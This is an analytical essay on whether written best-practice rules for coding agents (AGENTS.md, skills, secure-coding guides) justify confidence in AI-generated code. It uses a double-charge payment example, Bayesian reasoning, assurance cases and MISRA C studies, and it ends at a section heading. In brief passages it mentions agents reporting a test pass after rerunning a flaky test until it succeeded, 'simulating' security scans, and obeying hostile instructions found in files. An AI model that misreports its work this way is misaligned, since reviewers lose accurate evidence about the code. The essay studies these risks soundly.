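# Do Written Best-Practice Rules Justify Confidence in AI-Generated Software?

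## What encoded best practices are and who relies on them

Encoded best practices are advice on building good software, written down so that an AI system can read it or a tool can check code against it. The advice may concern style, testing, security or the rules of a particular business. Its newest users are coding agents, which are AI systems that read a code repository (the folder that holds a project's files and their history), edit files, run commands and tests, and report the result. More than 60,000 open-source projects use AGENTS.md, a common format for such instructions, according to the format's website.

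Teams write these rules to steer the agent. Some also cite them as a reason to trust the code. For example, they might argue that a login page should be safe because the agent had the security guide. How much confidence does this justify for a reviewer deciding whether to accept the code, and for a user who cannot inspect it? How does it compare with the confidence that testing, mathematical proof or independent review can give?

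The running example is a rule from a sample list of requirements in *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026): "Retrying a payment never creates a second transaction." Suppose a shop's app sends a payment request. The server records the payment, but the connection fails before the reply arrives, so the app sends the request again. Code that doesn't check for repeated requests charges the customer twice. A common remedy is for the app to attach a unique key to each payment, so the server can recognise the second request as a copy of the first. Programmers call an operation idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

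### How a coding agent works through a task

In a coding agent, a large language model chooses each step and a surrounding program, called the harness, carries it out. The harness supplies tools that run commands, search the web, and read or change files (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating AGENTS.md*).

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes how OpenAI's agent Codex works in a loop. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools, the project's own rules, a note on the current folder and the user's request. The model responds with either a tool request or a message to the user. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single task can take hundreds of rounds. The work ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes a closing message, such as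 "I added the architecture.md you asked for".

For the double charge, the rounds would resemble an example in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to that company's agent. The agent runs the test suite, reads the error output, searches for the payment code, reads it, edits it, runs the tests again and then reports back. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the agent ordinarily stops when the model judges that it has finished or needs more information. This can happen before anyone has looked at the code.

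A prompt also has a maximum length. When a long session reaches that limit, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, which can omit detailed instructions from early in the session. Anthropic therefore advises users to keep lasting rules in a file, which Claude Code can load again.

### The forms rules take

The simplest form of encoded best practices is the rules file, a text file in the repository, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that a coding agent loads as standing instructions. A sample on the AGENTS.md site contains the line "Single quotes, no semicolons" and the command that runs the tests. The format has no required sections. Kearns (2026) notes in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* that the file can also state what must be true before a change is complete. Files vary a good deal in length. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) show one of 21 lines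 and another of 329, and their survey found instructions on testing far more often than on security. Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines and wording concrete enough to verify, such as "Run npm test before committing" rather than "Test your changes".

A skill is a packaged set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for one type of task. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines it as a folder containing a file called SKILL.md. One sample skill is described as "Extract PDF text, fill forms, merge files. Use when handling PDFs." At the start of a session, the agent loads only the name and description of each skill, about 100 tokens (word fragments). The full instructions enter the prompt only when the agent activates the skill, so an inactive skill adds almost nothing. *What Should I Do?* (2026), a set of guidelines for software engineers who work with AI, suggests a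 skill that would send an agent's output to a different model for review.

Secure-coding guides explain how to prevent known kinds of attack. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) publishes one for AI assistants, with sample text that teams can paste into a rules file. One instruction is to "use parameterized queries for database access", a technique that keeps an attacker's input from running as a database command. OpenSSF bases the guide on expert opinion and recommendations in the literature, and invites experiments that might improve it. It also warns against pasting the whole sample, because irrelevant instructions make unnecessary or even incorrect code more likely.

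Most published coding standards predate coding agents and were written for human programmers. PEP 8, the style guide for the Python language, sets indentation at four spaces. The OWASP ASVS lists security requirements for web applications. A rules file can invoke a whole standard in one line, as OpenSSF's sample does with "follow PEP 8 and use type hints". Because that line doesn't reproduce PEP 8, its effect depends on what the model retained of the document from training, unless the agent looks it up.

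Finally, a team can build the rule into a tool. A linter is a program that scans source code for patterns that break a rule, such as a forbidden semicolon. A build check is any program that runs on each proposed change to a project and can block the change by failing. The table shows the payment rule in each form, with illustrative wording for the rules file, the skill and the check.

| Form | The payment rule in that form | If the agent disregards it |
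|---|---|---|
| Rules file | "A retried payment must never create a second transaction. Run the payment tests before finishing." | The change goes ahead |
| Skill | "Use when changing payment code", then steps for adding a key and a script that sends one payment twice | The change goes ahead |
| Secure-coding guide | No such rule in OpenSSF's sample; the nearest advice is to handle errors gracefully and log them | The change goes ahead |
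| Published standard | No counterpart in a style guide such as PEP 8 | The change goes ahead |
| Build check | A program that sends one payment twice and fails if it finds two transactions | The check still runs, and blocks a change that fails it |

The gaps in the middle of the table are typical of general guidance. It covers thousands of projects and cannot specify what a particular shop owes its customers, so someone on the project has to supply that rule.

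### Advice and checks

Every row of the table except the last describes advice, which is text that enters the prompt and makes some outputs more likely. Anthropic describes its rules files as "context, not enforced configuration" and warns that if two instructions conflict, the model may pick one arbitrarily. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) adds that the model follows a written prohibition most of the time but can fail to do so in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when a file it opens contains hostile instructions. For anything that must never happen, the company recommends a hook, which is a command that the harness runs at a fixed point in the agent's work. A hook can inspect an action before it takes place and block it, regardless of the model's output.

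A check that the agent is instructed to run falls in between. The AGENTS.md site says agents will try to run the test commands in the file and fix failures before finishing. The tests may be strict, but whether they run still depends on the model. OpenSSF's sample text doesn't even require a real run. It instructs the assistant to "run or simulate" security scanners until the code passes, and a simulated scan is only the model's guess at what a scanner would report.

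One therefore has to measure how often agents follow advice, usually by the compliance rate, which is the share of applicable rules that an agent followed in a piece of work. A blocking check makes that measurement unnecessary for the violations it can detect, but it may miss others. Sion and April's sample includes an imagined report on the payment rule, in which a simple retry produces two transactions and the check catches it. The same report lists simultaneous retries across several servers as unverified, because the test setup does not model them. Some hooks also call a language model, so although they run every time, their verdicts still depend on the model's judgement.

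### Evidence about the work and evidence about the software

A rules file is process evidence, which is evidence about how software was made, such as the rules given and the steps taken. Product evidence, such as test results, proofs and code inspections, comes from the software itself. The distinction is much older than AI-generated software. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, part of a study of the Space Shuttle's software, uses it to classify the work of outside checkers. Its committee concluded that attention to the process without detailed technical review of the product does not guarantee a good product. The committee still supported process review, because examining the product exhaustively is too expensive and looking at the process adds some confidence.

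Product evidence needs something to measure the product against. The requirement is what people need from the software; the specification is the written statement of what it must do. Sion and April express the relation between them in two formulas, following earlier work by Zave and Jackson:

S ∧ W ⊨ R  and  P ⊨ S

R is the requirement, S the specification, W the assumptions about the world in which the software runs, and P the program. The first formula means that the specification and the assumptions together guarantee the requirement. The second means that the program satisfies the specification. In the payment case, R is that no customer pays twice for one order. S might be that two requests with the same key produce one transaction, and W that the app reuses the key when it retries. If the app creates a new key each time, W is false, and customers can pay twice even though the program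 satisfies its specification.

A test pairs an input with a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether the program's output is right. For the payment rule, the input is a request, a lost reply and a second request. A good oracle counts the stored transactions and passes the code only if there is exactly one. A poor oracle checks for the message "payment successful" after the retry, so it passes code that charges twice. Tests can also mislead when the agent can read them, because it can then write code that satisfies those tests and little else. Researchers guard against this with hidden tests, which check the specified behaviour but can't be seen by the agent writing the code. To find out whether tests or reviewers notice mistakes, researchers deliberately insert bugs, called seeded faults, such as deleting the line that looks up the payment key.

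### Three kinds of independence

Who does the checking matters as well. Engineers distinguish verification, which asks whether the software matches its specification, from validation, which asks whether it meets the need. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, covers both in the current edition of its standard IEEE 1012. The standard separates technical, managerial and financial independence, and the National Academies' committee explains what each demands:

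- Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in development and formed their own understanding of the problem. They should also have their own tools, or at least test the tools they share with the developers.
- Managerial independence puts the checkers in a separate organisation, where they choose what to examine, by which methods and on what schedule.
- Financial independence places their budget outside the developers' control, so that nobody can end an awkward inquiry by moving the money.

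A colleague who wrote none of the payment code has some technical independence, but lacks managerial and financial independence if they report to the manager whose launch date is at stake. NASA's *SWE-141*, an entry in the agency's software handbook, calls for all three kinds on its most critical projects, including human spaceflight. However, the US Air Force told the National Academies' committee that the further checkers were from daily development, the later their findings arrived. The committee also described teams who work beside the developers and share their checklists and procedures. It judged these teams barely independent and at risk of approving the group's mistakes without noticing.

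Sion and April apply the three kinds of independence to AI agents. They divide technical independence into two parts. Context independence means that the checker has not seen the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests, and model independence means that it runs on a different AI model. Managerial independence requires that the builder does not start, configure or stop the checker. They replace financial independence with independence of incentive, because a checker that is rewarded when the tests pass has the same incentive as the builder to see them pass.

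### What the reviewer and the user can see

A reviewer can check the agent's payment change by reading the edited lines, sending the same payment twice, or deleting the key lookup to see whether any test fails. But reviewers have limited time. Sion and April argue that line-by-line reading cannot keep up with the volume of code agents produce, and that people should examine the evidence about the code instead. Aleti (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*, likewise wants developers to inspect selected signals and justifications rather than the raw output.

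The shopper about to press "pay" can do none of this. They have someone's word that the team follows good practice, and perhaps a badge or a record of months without a double charge. Readers of scientific papers are often in the same position. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) holds that a sceptical reader could reasonably dismiss a manuscript whose authors did not fully explain how they used AI. The paper offers a scale for rating how well scientists monitored the AI's part in their work, but acknowledges that a rating does not confirm the results.

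Aleti treats trustworthiness as a property of the system, separate from anyone's attitude towards it. A shopper, for example, may trust a bad payment page or distrust a sound one. Confidence is warranted when it is no stronger than the evidence supports and would fall if the software were worse. The shopper's confidence is warranted only if its basis, such as a badge or a reputation, would change once the page began charging people twice.

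### The claim, as its defenders put it

Balter and Wheeler (2025) argue in *New OpenSSF Guidance on AI Code Assistant Instructions* that because the models' training data contains a great deal of insecure code, anyone who wants secure code has to ask for it. OpenSSF expects security instructions to mean "fewer vulnerabilities making it into your codebase". The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) likewise argues that Project CodeGuard, a collection of security rules and skills donated by Cisco, should keep the agent from writing flaws that a scanner could only find later.

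*Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (Barba, 2026) argues more broadly, from scientific computing, that instruction files, tests and records of decisions all help readers who lack the author's background knowledge, such as a student who inherits the code or an agent at the start of every session. Scientists long neglected these habits because they took effort right away and the benefits came years later. Agents now draft the documents with little effort and benefit from them immediately, so other people have more to examine. *What Should I Do?* adds that if a team moved its guidelines into the agent's instructions, developers could check that the agent had followed them.

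These defenders claim that good rules make an agent's mistakes rarer and its work easier to check, so a reviewer or user who learns that such rules were in force has reason to be more confident in the code. This is harder to dismiss than a promise of correct software, which none of them makes. Barba concedes that "a test you do not read is worthless", and ITdaily's *Cisco Releases CodeGuard* reports that Cisco presents its rules as an extra layer of security that neither guarantees safe output nor replaces review by colleagues.

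## The argument from good rules to trustworthy code

Suppose a reviewer hears that the agent had good rules and concludes that the new payment page will not charge anyone twice. That conclusion depends on several claims that people seldom state:

1. The rule is sound, so code that obeys it really does prevent double charges.
2. The rules as a whole cover the hazards that matter, including those peculiar to this shop.
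3. They are current. The payment provider may have changed how it handles repeated requests since someone wrote them.
4. They fit the task. A rule for card payments may be wrong for refunds.
5. The agent reads them.
6. The agent follows them.
7. Someone can tell whether it did.

If one of these claims is false, the reviewer no longer has a good reason to think the code is correct. It may still be correct, since the model might have written it properly without any rules.

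### Where the links fail

Engineers had trouble with every one of these links long before AI. *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations* (Kletz, 1981), a safety newsletter from the chemical company ICI, describes a computer-controlled reactor at another company. If a fault occurred, the program was to sound an alarm and leave all controlled variables as they were. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, when a false signal indicated low oil in a gearbox. The computer sounded the alarm and held its settings, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air through a relief valve.

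In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote at the software engineering conference FSE, Shaw (2026) retells a simplified version of this accident and traces it to the words "controlled variables". The system engineers meant physical quantities, such as the temperature and pressure in the reactor, but the programmers thought the phrase meant values in the software, such as the setting of a valve. Kletz, who doesn't mention a misreading, blames designers who never asked what the computer would do in each situation, and warns against blanket instructions of the form "When a fault develops, do this." In both accounts, the computer caused the accident by following its instructions exactly.

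The payment rule has a similar weakness. In "Retrying a payment never creates a second transaction", the word "transaction" could mean a row in the shop's database or a charge on the customer's card. An agent that takes it to mean the row might write code that discards the duplicate row after the card company has already charged the customer twice.

Rules can also fail by not covering a case, which is harder to notice. By 1981 ICI was filling many of its drains and flare stacks with nitrogen to keep out air, and explosions in them had become rare. Kletz reports an explosion in a pit that had no nitrogen supply because its designers expected it to hold only water. Some oil got in with the water, and a damaged pump produced the spark. Shaw gives a more recent example from July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows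 computers. The company's practice of validating code had not covered data such as this file. As Shaw paraphrases the company's first analysis, it had validated its last code release in February and had since sent out only data.

Some hazards never reach a rules file because nobody knows about them. Shaw cites an engineer whose software measured wafers in a semiconductor factory. He changed data that he believed only his component used, and other teams that had come to depend on it complained. Shaw argues that much of what makes software fit for its purpose is similarly hidden, including the reasons behind old design decisions and expectations that clients don't think to mention. Very little of this reaches the written records that AI models train on.

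People also stop following rules. ICI's instructions called for flameproof sheets over any drain near welding work. Over the years everyone switched to polythene, which was cheaper but flammable, and eventually a spark set a drain alight. Kletz couldn't say whether the managers had approved the change, ignored it or failed to notice it. Anyone who trusted the written instruction would have been wrong about what covered the drains. Coding agents can also depart from their instructions, and researchers now measure how often they do.

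### How the doubts add up

Suppose ten rules apply to a payment change, and the agent follows each 90% of the time, independently of the others. It follows all ten in about 35% of such changes (0.9¹⁰). To follow all ten 90% of the time, it would need to follow each one about 99% of the time.

It is a strong assumption that the agent breaks each rule independently of the others. If it sometimes fails to load the rules file, for example, it may break many rules in those changes and none in the rest. With ten rules, each followed in 90% of changes, the agent could follow all ten in as many as 90% of changes if the lapses all fell in the same 10%, or in none if each change broke exactly one rule. A reviewer therefore can't infer much about whole changes from the compliance rate for single rules unless someone has also measured how often lapses occur together.

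The same arithmetic applies to the argument as a whole. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets out a method for writing assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system has some property, such as safety. An assurance case divides its main claim into subclaims and supports those with evidence. If the subclaims are independent and together imply the main claim, confidence in the main claim is the product of the confidence in each subclaim. With 95% confidence in each of the seven links listed above, the product is about 70%. A more cautious method adds up the doubts and does not require independence. Seven doubts of 5% add up to 35%, which leaves at least 65% confidence in the main claim.

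Such figures are rough at best. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study by Graydon and Holloway of twelve methods for quantifying confidence in assurance cases, all of which could produce implausible results. The calculation also understates confidence if it counts rules that don't affect the claim. An agent that uses double quotation marks where the file requires single ones breaks a rule but doesn't cause a double charge, so the calculation for the payment claim should include only the rules that prevent double charges.

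### A class of changes or this change

A team can draw confidence from rules in two ways. The first is to show that agents with the rules produce good code more often than agents without them. This is a claim about a whole class of changes, and establishing it takes an experiment in which the same agent attempts the same tasks with and without the rules, and someone judges the results by a sound method. The reviewer can then treat the new payment change as another member of that class.

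Alternatively, the team can check this particular change against the rules. The check works if faulty code tends to fail it, whether or not the agent has read the rules.

An experiment gives the same figure for every change in the class, so it can't help the reviewer find the faulty ones. The figure also applies only as far as the model, the rules and the tasks resemble those in the experiment. Comparing existing projects with and without rules files gives even weaker evidence, because a team that writes careful rules may also test more and hire better programmers. Its code could then be better even if the rules had no effect.

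### What a piece of evidence is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a reviewer should learn from either kind of evidence. In its usual form it is:

P(correct | evidence) = P(correct) × P(evidence | correct) ÷ P(evidence)

In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 payment changes are correct and 200 are faulty. A reviewer who knows nothing else about a change should be 80% confident that it is correct.

| What the reviewer learns | Correct changes that fit (of 800) | Faulty changes that fit (of 200) | Confidence afterwards |
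|---|---|---|---|
| The project had a rules file | 480 (60%) | 120 (60%) | 80% |
| A rule checker passed the change | 784 (98%) | 140 (70%) | 85% |
| Tests that share the author's misreading passed | 784 (98%) | 120 (60%) | 87% |
| Hidden tests passed | 784 (98%) | 20 (10%) | 97.5% |

The rules file adds no confidence here because it is equally common with correct and faulty code. The rule checker adds a little, since it passes nearly all the good code but also most of the bad. Code can follow every rule it checks and still charge a customer twice. Hidden tests add much more confidence than the checker, entirely because they stop more faulty changes.

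Whoever wrote the tests in the third row took "transaction" to mean a database row. The tests count database rows, so code that charges the card twice passes. Even if the tests are numerous and strict and the code passes them all, the reviewer's confidence should rise only from 80% to 87%. A second set of tests based on the same misreading would not raise it further.

A failed check can be more informative than a passed one. In this example the rule checker rejects 16 correct changes and 60 faulty ones, so a rejection should cut the reviewer's confidence from 80% to 21%. The drop is this large only if correct code rarely breaks the rules. A checker that also flagged harmless style differences would reject many more correct changes, so its rejections would be weaker evidence of a fault.

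Rules can also make code more likely to be correct before it is tested. Suppose an experiment had shown that agents with these rules produce correct code 90% of the time instead of 80%. Among changes that pass the hidden tests, the faulty share would fall from about 2.5% to 1.1%. This is the best case for using rules and tests together, but without such an experiment, the reviewer has no grounds for assuming the 90% figure.

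Bloomfield and Rushby make the same comparison a requirement of assurance. Evidence for a claim must also discriminate between the claim and its negation, and they recommend judging this by asking how likely the evidence would be in each case. One measure they describe, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) ÷ (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Here e is the evidence and c is the claim. The measure is zero when the evidence is equally likely whether or not the claim is true. With the invented figures, it is 0 for the rules file, 0.17 for the rule checker, 0.24 for the tests with the misreading and 0.81 for the hidden tests. In practice, Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer rough grades such as "low" and "high" to numbers.

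Their example concerns a test oracle that engineers had validated extensively on the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, that validation is no evidence of how the oracle handles the changed parts, and they give it a weight of zero. A team is in much the same position if it cites last year's record with a rules file after changing both the model and the payment provider.

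In Kletz's account of the drain fire, someone tested the air in the drain with a gas detector before the work began and found no gas. The detector needed air to work, and there may have been too much vapour under the sheet for it to respond, so it could have given the same reading whether the drain was clean or dangerous.

Loosely worded evidence can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby note that almost any unreliable system will eventually pass a given number of tests if nobody counts the failures along the way. They would therefore replace "passed N tests" with a claim of N successes in a row and no other failures. An agent's report of a pass is misleading in the same way if the agent reran an erratic payment test until it succeeded.

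They call anything that would defeat an argument a defeater, and distinguish two kinds. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak or too loosely connected to the claim to support it, as with the gas detector. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a bank statement with two charges for one order. They want engineers to search for both kinds and record what they find, because people building a case for a system tend to interpret everything in its favour. If a rules file is the only proof offered that a payment page is safe, the argument can be undercut at each of the seven links.

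### Required and achieved values

Shaw proposes a record, called a credential, that would make some of these gaps visible. Each entry lists an attribute, its value, the credibility of that value and its provenance, meaning where it came from. Shaw's example is latency, the delay before a system responds. One entry gives the requirement of at most 10 milliseconds 90% of the time. Another gives a benchmark result of 8 ± 2 milliseconds with high credibility, and a third gives an observed 9 ± 5 milliseconds with low credibility. A credential can also include human judgement, such as a medium-credibility warning about risky interactions.

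A credential for the payment page might contain these entries, which are illustrative:

| Attribute | Value | Credibility | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges per order after a retry | Exactly one | Always | Requirement, from the rules file |
| Charges per order after a retry | One in each of 500 trials | High | Hidden tests, one retry at a time |
| Charges per order after simultaneous retries | Probably one | Low | Reviewer's judgement |

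The rules file supplies only the first row, which records what the team wants. People who cite the file as a reason to trust the code treat a required value as an achieved one. The file is still useful, because without the first row nobody would know which results to look for in the other two.

### Trust that depends on the code

Warranted confidence is similar to warranted trust, as described in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020). The paper holds that trust should always concern an explicit contract, such as "this page charges once per order". Trust is warranted if it comes from the system's ability to keep the contract, so changing that ability would, in principle, change the trust.

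Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both better interfaces and better models. But a user who trusts a model because of its interface would still trust it if someone made its predictions worse. Jacovi and colleagues call that trust unwarranted, even if the model happens to be good. A rules file can work the same way, since a careful team may produce both a good file and good code.

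They also suggest a test that measures people's trust before and after a change in the system's real quality. For the payment page, a researcher could ask reviewers how confident they are, secretly delete the line that looks up the payment key, and ask a second group of reviewers. The answers should change if reviewers see the results of hidden tests, but will not change if they see only the rules file.

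A good experiment on rules can justify confidence in programs written under those rules as a class, and that confidence should fall if a later experiment finds no benefit. But the result for the class stays the same when somebody breaks this particular payment page, so by this standard the experiment isn't enough to justify confidence in the page.

Jacovi and colleagues accept that a good process can be a legitimate basis for trust. They call trust intrinsic when the user understands how a system actually reached its decision and finds that it matches what a sound process should look like. A rules file doesn't meet that condition because it describes only the intended process, not how the code actually came about. A log of the agent's steps would come closer.

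Their alternative is extrinsic trust, which rests on the system's behaviour and is only as good as the method of evaluation. It can come from tests, performance in use or an expert's opinion. *Trust in AI* (2022) goes further and argues that interaction with a system as a black box is necessary and sufficient for trust, while insight into its workings is neither. For the payment page, trust would then depend heavily on which interactions are chosen. Months of ordinary purchases may include very few lost replies, so the page could have a clean record even if its code charges twice whenever a reply is lost.

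### What the shopper can borrow

The shopper has to rely on other people's evidence. Hardwig argues in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that this can be rational. A layperson may have no evidence for a claim and lack the training to understand it, but still have good reason to believe that an expert has the evidence. No one can investigate everything, so people who refused to rely on experts would have cruder and less reliable beliefs.

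Hardwig adds that one person may rely on a second who relies on a third, but the chain must end with somebody who has the evidence. The layperson's good reason for belief is a reason to think that that last person carried out the necessary inquiry.

A shopper may rely on a security badge whose issuer relied on the team's written policy, which was based on the agent's rules file. Whoever wrote that file may be an expert who has investigated how payments go wrong in general. That investigation can support the claim that payment keys prevent double charges, but not the claim that this page uses them correctly, which nobody else in the chain has checked. If an auditor sent the same payment twice and counted the charges, the chain would end with someone who had investigated that second claim, as Hardwig requires.

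The shopper can do little to find out which kind of chain it is. Hardwig argues that a layperson's questions will expose only the more obvious frauds, and that any further check on an expert means relying on other experts.

*Epistemic Dependence* also makes a more contentious claim, that a layperson's good reason to trust an expert is not itself evidence for what the expert believes. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* rejects this and treats such a reason as evidence. Hardwig anticipates the objection and replies that most of his argument holds as long as the layperson's reasons depend on the expert's. The shopper doesn't need to settle the dispute, because on both views the badge is worth something only if somebody examined the page.

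### When polish stops being a signal

Reviewers have long treated tidy code as a sign that the programmer was also careful with the logic. Clear names and thorough documentation took time, and a programmer who spent time on them had probably spent time on the logic as well. If an agent can produce the same polish with almost no effort, whether or not the logic is right, reviewers can no longer infer much from it.

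Suppose, again with invented numbers, that polish appears in 70% of correct human-written changes and 35% of faulty ones. By Bayes' rule, seeing polish should raise a reviewer's confidence that a change is correct from 80% to 89%. If an agent polishes 95% of its changes whether or not they are correct, the reviewer's confidence should stay at 80%.

The closest measurement comes from scientific writing. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) examined manuscripts in three online archives. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among papers written without AI help, but a lower chance among those written with it. Publication is an imperfect measure of quality and prose is not code, but this is direct evidence that a familiar sign of quality can mean something different when a machine produces it.

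This doesn't mean that AI help is a bad sign. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) analysed 69,209 health informatics articles indexed in PubMed and concluded that AI-assisted writing is not simply a marker of weaker scholarship. Editors have already accepted most articles in such a database, so this sample would miss many of the poor manuscripts in the archives. The two findings are compatible in any case, because polished writing can stop being a useful sign of quality even if AI-assisted work is no worse on average.

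The evidence for code is less direct. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compares human and AI code. It finds that generated code is often compact and regular, and warns that quality tools calibrated on human code may overvalue compactness. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) describes open-source maintainers overwhelmed by plausible-looking but poor contributions, because AI has made code take less effort to produce and more effort to evaluate.

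Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, drew on a sample of 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads to build a theory of how AI affects code review. They propose that reviewers look less closely at polished code and therefore miss more problems. As one practitioner put it, "Plausible violations are harder to catch than obvious ones." If so, style rules could do some harm by making faulty code look more trustworthy. They also propose an opposite effect, in which reviewers who distrust AI code examine it more closely. They present all this as a theory for others to test.

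Reviewers seem to be turning to other signals. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about pull requests (proposed changes to a project) written largely by AI. When the contributor was a newcomer, 82.4% gave great weight to a professional response to feedback and 81.2% to evidence of testing, but only 23.4% to an active profile on the code-hosting site GitHub. A vague or generic AI-written description was the most common reason to put off a review.

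Rahman and colleagues suggest that it is hard to respond well to feedback without understanding the change. That may stop being true, since a contributor can pass the reviewer's comment to an agent and post its answer. Evidence of testing should remain useful for longer if the reviewer can rerun the tests, because the result then depends on the code. The survey recorded which signals reviewers value, but did not measure whether those signals predict correct code.

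A rules file was once a sign that somebody had thought hard about the project, but agents can now draft these files too, as Barba observed of documentation in general. Losing that signal affects what a reviewer can infer about the author's care, but some rules still improve the code directly. For example, a parameterised query gives the same protection however little effort it took to write.

### What rules can do that tests rarely can

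Rules preserve lessons that people forget. Kletz recalls serious accidents that happened again at ICI after ten years or more, because staff had changed and nobody remembered the earlier ones. In the same newsletter, Glanville describes the company's project specifications as one useful part of its memory. Six engineers had reviewed them in 1980, partly to add the company's latest experience. Coding agents need such a memory even more than new staff do, since they may start each session without any record of the last one. One respondent to Rahman and colleagues' survey works on a team that updates its agent's instructions whenever a review comment leads to a meaningful change in the code.

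Testing can miss software faults, which Kletz warns can lie hidden until a rare combination of conditions sets them off. Brazendale (1995), writing about computers in the process industries, argues that testing a system at the end of development is therefore not enough, and that engineers must also attend to the procedures for designing, building and maintaining it. Shaw similarly argues that developers have to build in security from the start.

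Simultaneous retries show how a rule can help. Two copies of a payment request may reach two servers within a few milliseconds of each other. Each server checks for an earlier payment, finds none and records a new one. A test could pass thousands of times without hitting the brief interval that exposes the fault. Suppose the team adds a rule that the database must refuse a second payment with the same key. The database then rejects the duplicate whatever the timing, and a reviewer can confirm the restriction exists by reading a line or two of the database's definition.

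The rule lets a reviewer verify, by reading the code, a property that tests rarely check. It would not protect the customer if the code contacted the card company before writing to the database, so someone would have to foresee that hazard and write another rule for it.

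## What coding standards and certification achieved for human-written software

Programmers were writing lessons from experience into shared standards long before coding agents existed. A consortium of British car companies published one widely adopted standard, MISRA C, in 1998 and revised it in 2004. C runs much of the software inside cars and other machines, but the language allows some statements without fully defining their effect. For instance, "a[i] = ++i" uses a number and changes it in the same step, so different compilers can produce different results. The 2004 edition has 141 rules meant to keep programmers from writing such statements. Tools can check many of these rules, so researchers could compare rule violations with the faults that programmers later found.

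### False alarms and the cost of obeying

*Language subsetting in an industrial context* (Hatton, 2005) sorts coding rules into three groups. Some concern only style, such as how to name variables. Others, such as the ban on the "goto" statement, might prevent failures, but nobody has measured whether they do. The rest forbid practices that measurements have linked to failures, such as using a variable before giving it a value. Commercial C code contains about eight faults of this last kind per thousand lines.

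Hatton checked seven commercial packages, including an engine management system and a television set-top box, against the 1998 and 2004 editions of MISRA C. The packages totalled about 135,000 lines. The 1998 edition produced about 50 false alarms for every real fault, and the 2004 edition about 35. One 2004 rule rejects the harmless statement "float32 = 1.5".

False alarms matter because a team that must comply has to edit the code for those as well, and any edit can break something. Let f be the number of real faults that the rules detect, g the number of false alarms, and p the probability that an edit introduces a new fault. Once the team has edited everything, (f + g)p faults remain. Compliance has made the code worse if that number is larger than f, which happens when:

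f/g < p/(1 − p)

Hatton takes the probability that an edit introduces a fault to be about 0.15, based on a 1984 study by Adams of corrections to software. If a team edits the code in response to eight real faults and 280 false alarms, its 288 edits remove eight faults and add about 43. Compliance would reduce the number of faults only if fewer than one edit in 36 introduced a new one.

The figure of 0.15 probably overstates the danger. Adams studied attempts to correct software faults, whereas one of the noisiest rules in Hatton's data requires brackets around the body of an "if" or a loop. Adding brackets is much less likely to break a program than correcting a fault. But Hatton did not measure how often such edits go wrong, so the calculation shows only that compliance could do harm.

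### Do violations point to faults?

Boogerd and Moonen (2008), in *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards*, tested MISRA C against the history of a project at the chip company NXP. The project was driver software, about 91,000 lines of C, for a small card that lets a phone receive television. Its programmers had used no coding standard, so the code still contained violations to study.

Boogerd and Moonen ran a MISRA checker on 214 versions of the software. They followed each violation until the line was changed or deleted, then checked the project's database to see whether that change fixed a fault. Fixes had touched 17% of all lines in the project's history, so flagging lines at random would have been right about 17% of the time. Programmers had broken 72 of the 141 rules at least once. Of those 72, only nine identified lines that were later fixed significantly better than chance, and violations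 of 29 were never on lines that a fix later touched.

The method somewhat underestimates how well the rules find faults. It counts a violation as a false alarm if nobody had changed the line by the end of the project, though the line may still contain an undiscovered fault. It also misses repairs that only add code, such as inserting a forgotten input check.

In *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults*, Boogerd and Moonen (2009) repeated the exercise on a larger and more mature NXP television component. This time 10 of 88 rules did better than chance, but only one of them, a rule about declarations, had also done so in the earlier project. Two sets of that size picked at random would also share about one rule. Some of the ten may have passed by luck, since a test at the usual 5% level could pick out about four of 88 rules even if all were useless. The list was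 not all noise, though, since three of the ten concerned conversions between types of number, which one of the project's architects also named as a likely source of faults.

Even a reliable correlation would not establish the cause. In the larger project, violations of 15 rules became more common as faults became rarer. Boogerd and Moonen suggest that this could happen if programmers who fix faults add comments explaining the repairs in a style that MISRA C forbids, because each repair would then add a violation. Violations and faults could also increase together because confusing code leads to both, even if neither causes the other.

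These studies can help a team decide which warnings to investigate first in existing code. They can't show how many faults the programmers would have avoided by following the rules from the start, because nobody on either project did so. Boogerd and Moonen advise starting with a few rules that suit the project and adding others once they prove to be good predictors. This is also a sensible way to manage a rules file, though the team needs a good record of past faults in its code.

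### Security practices and reported vulnerabilities

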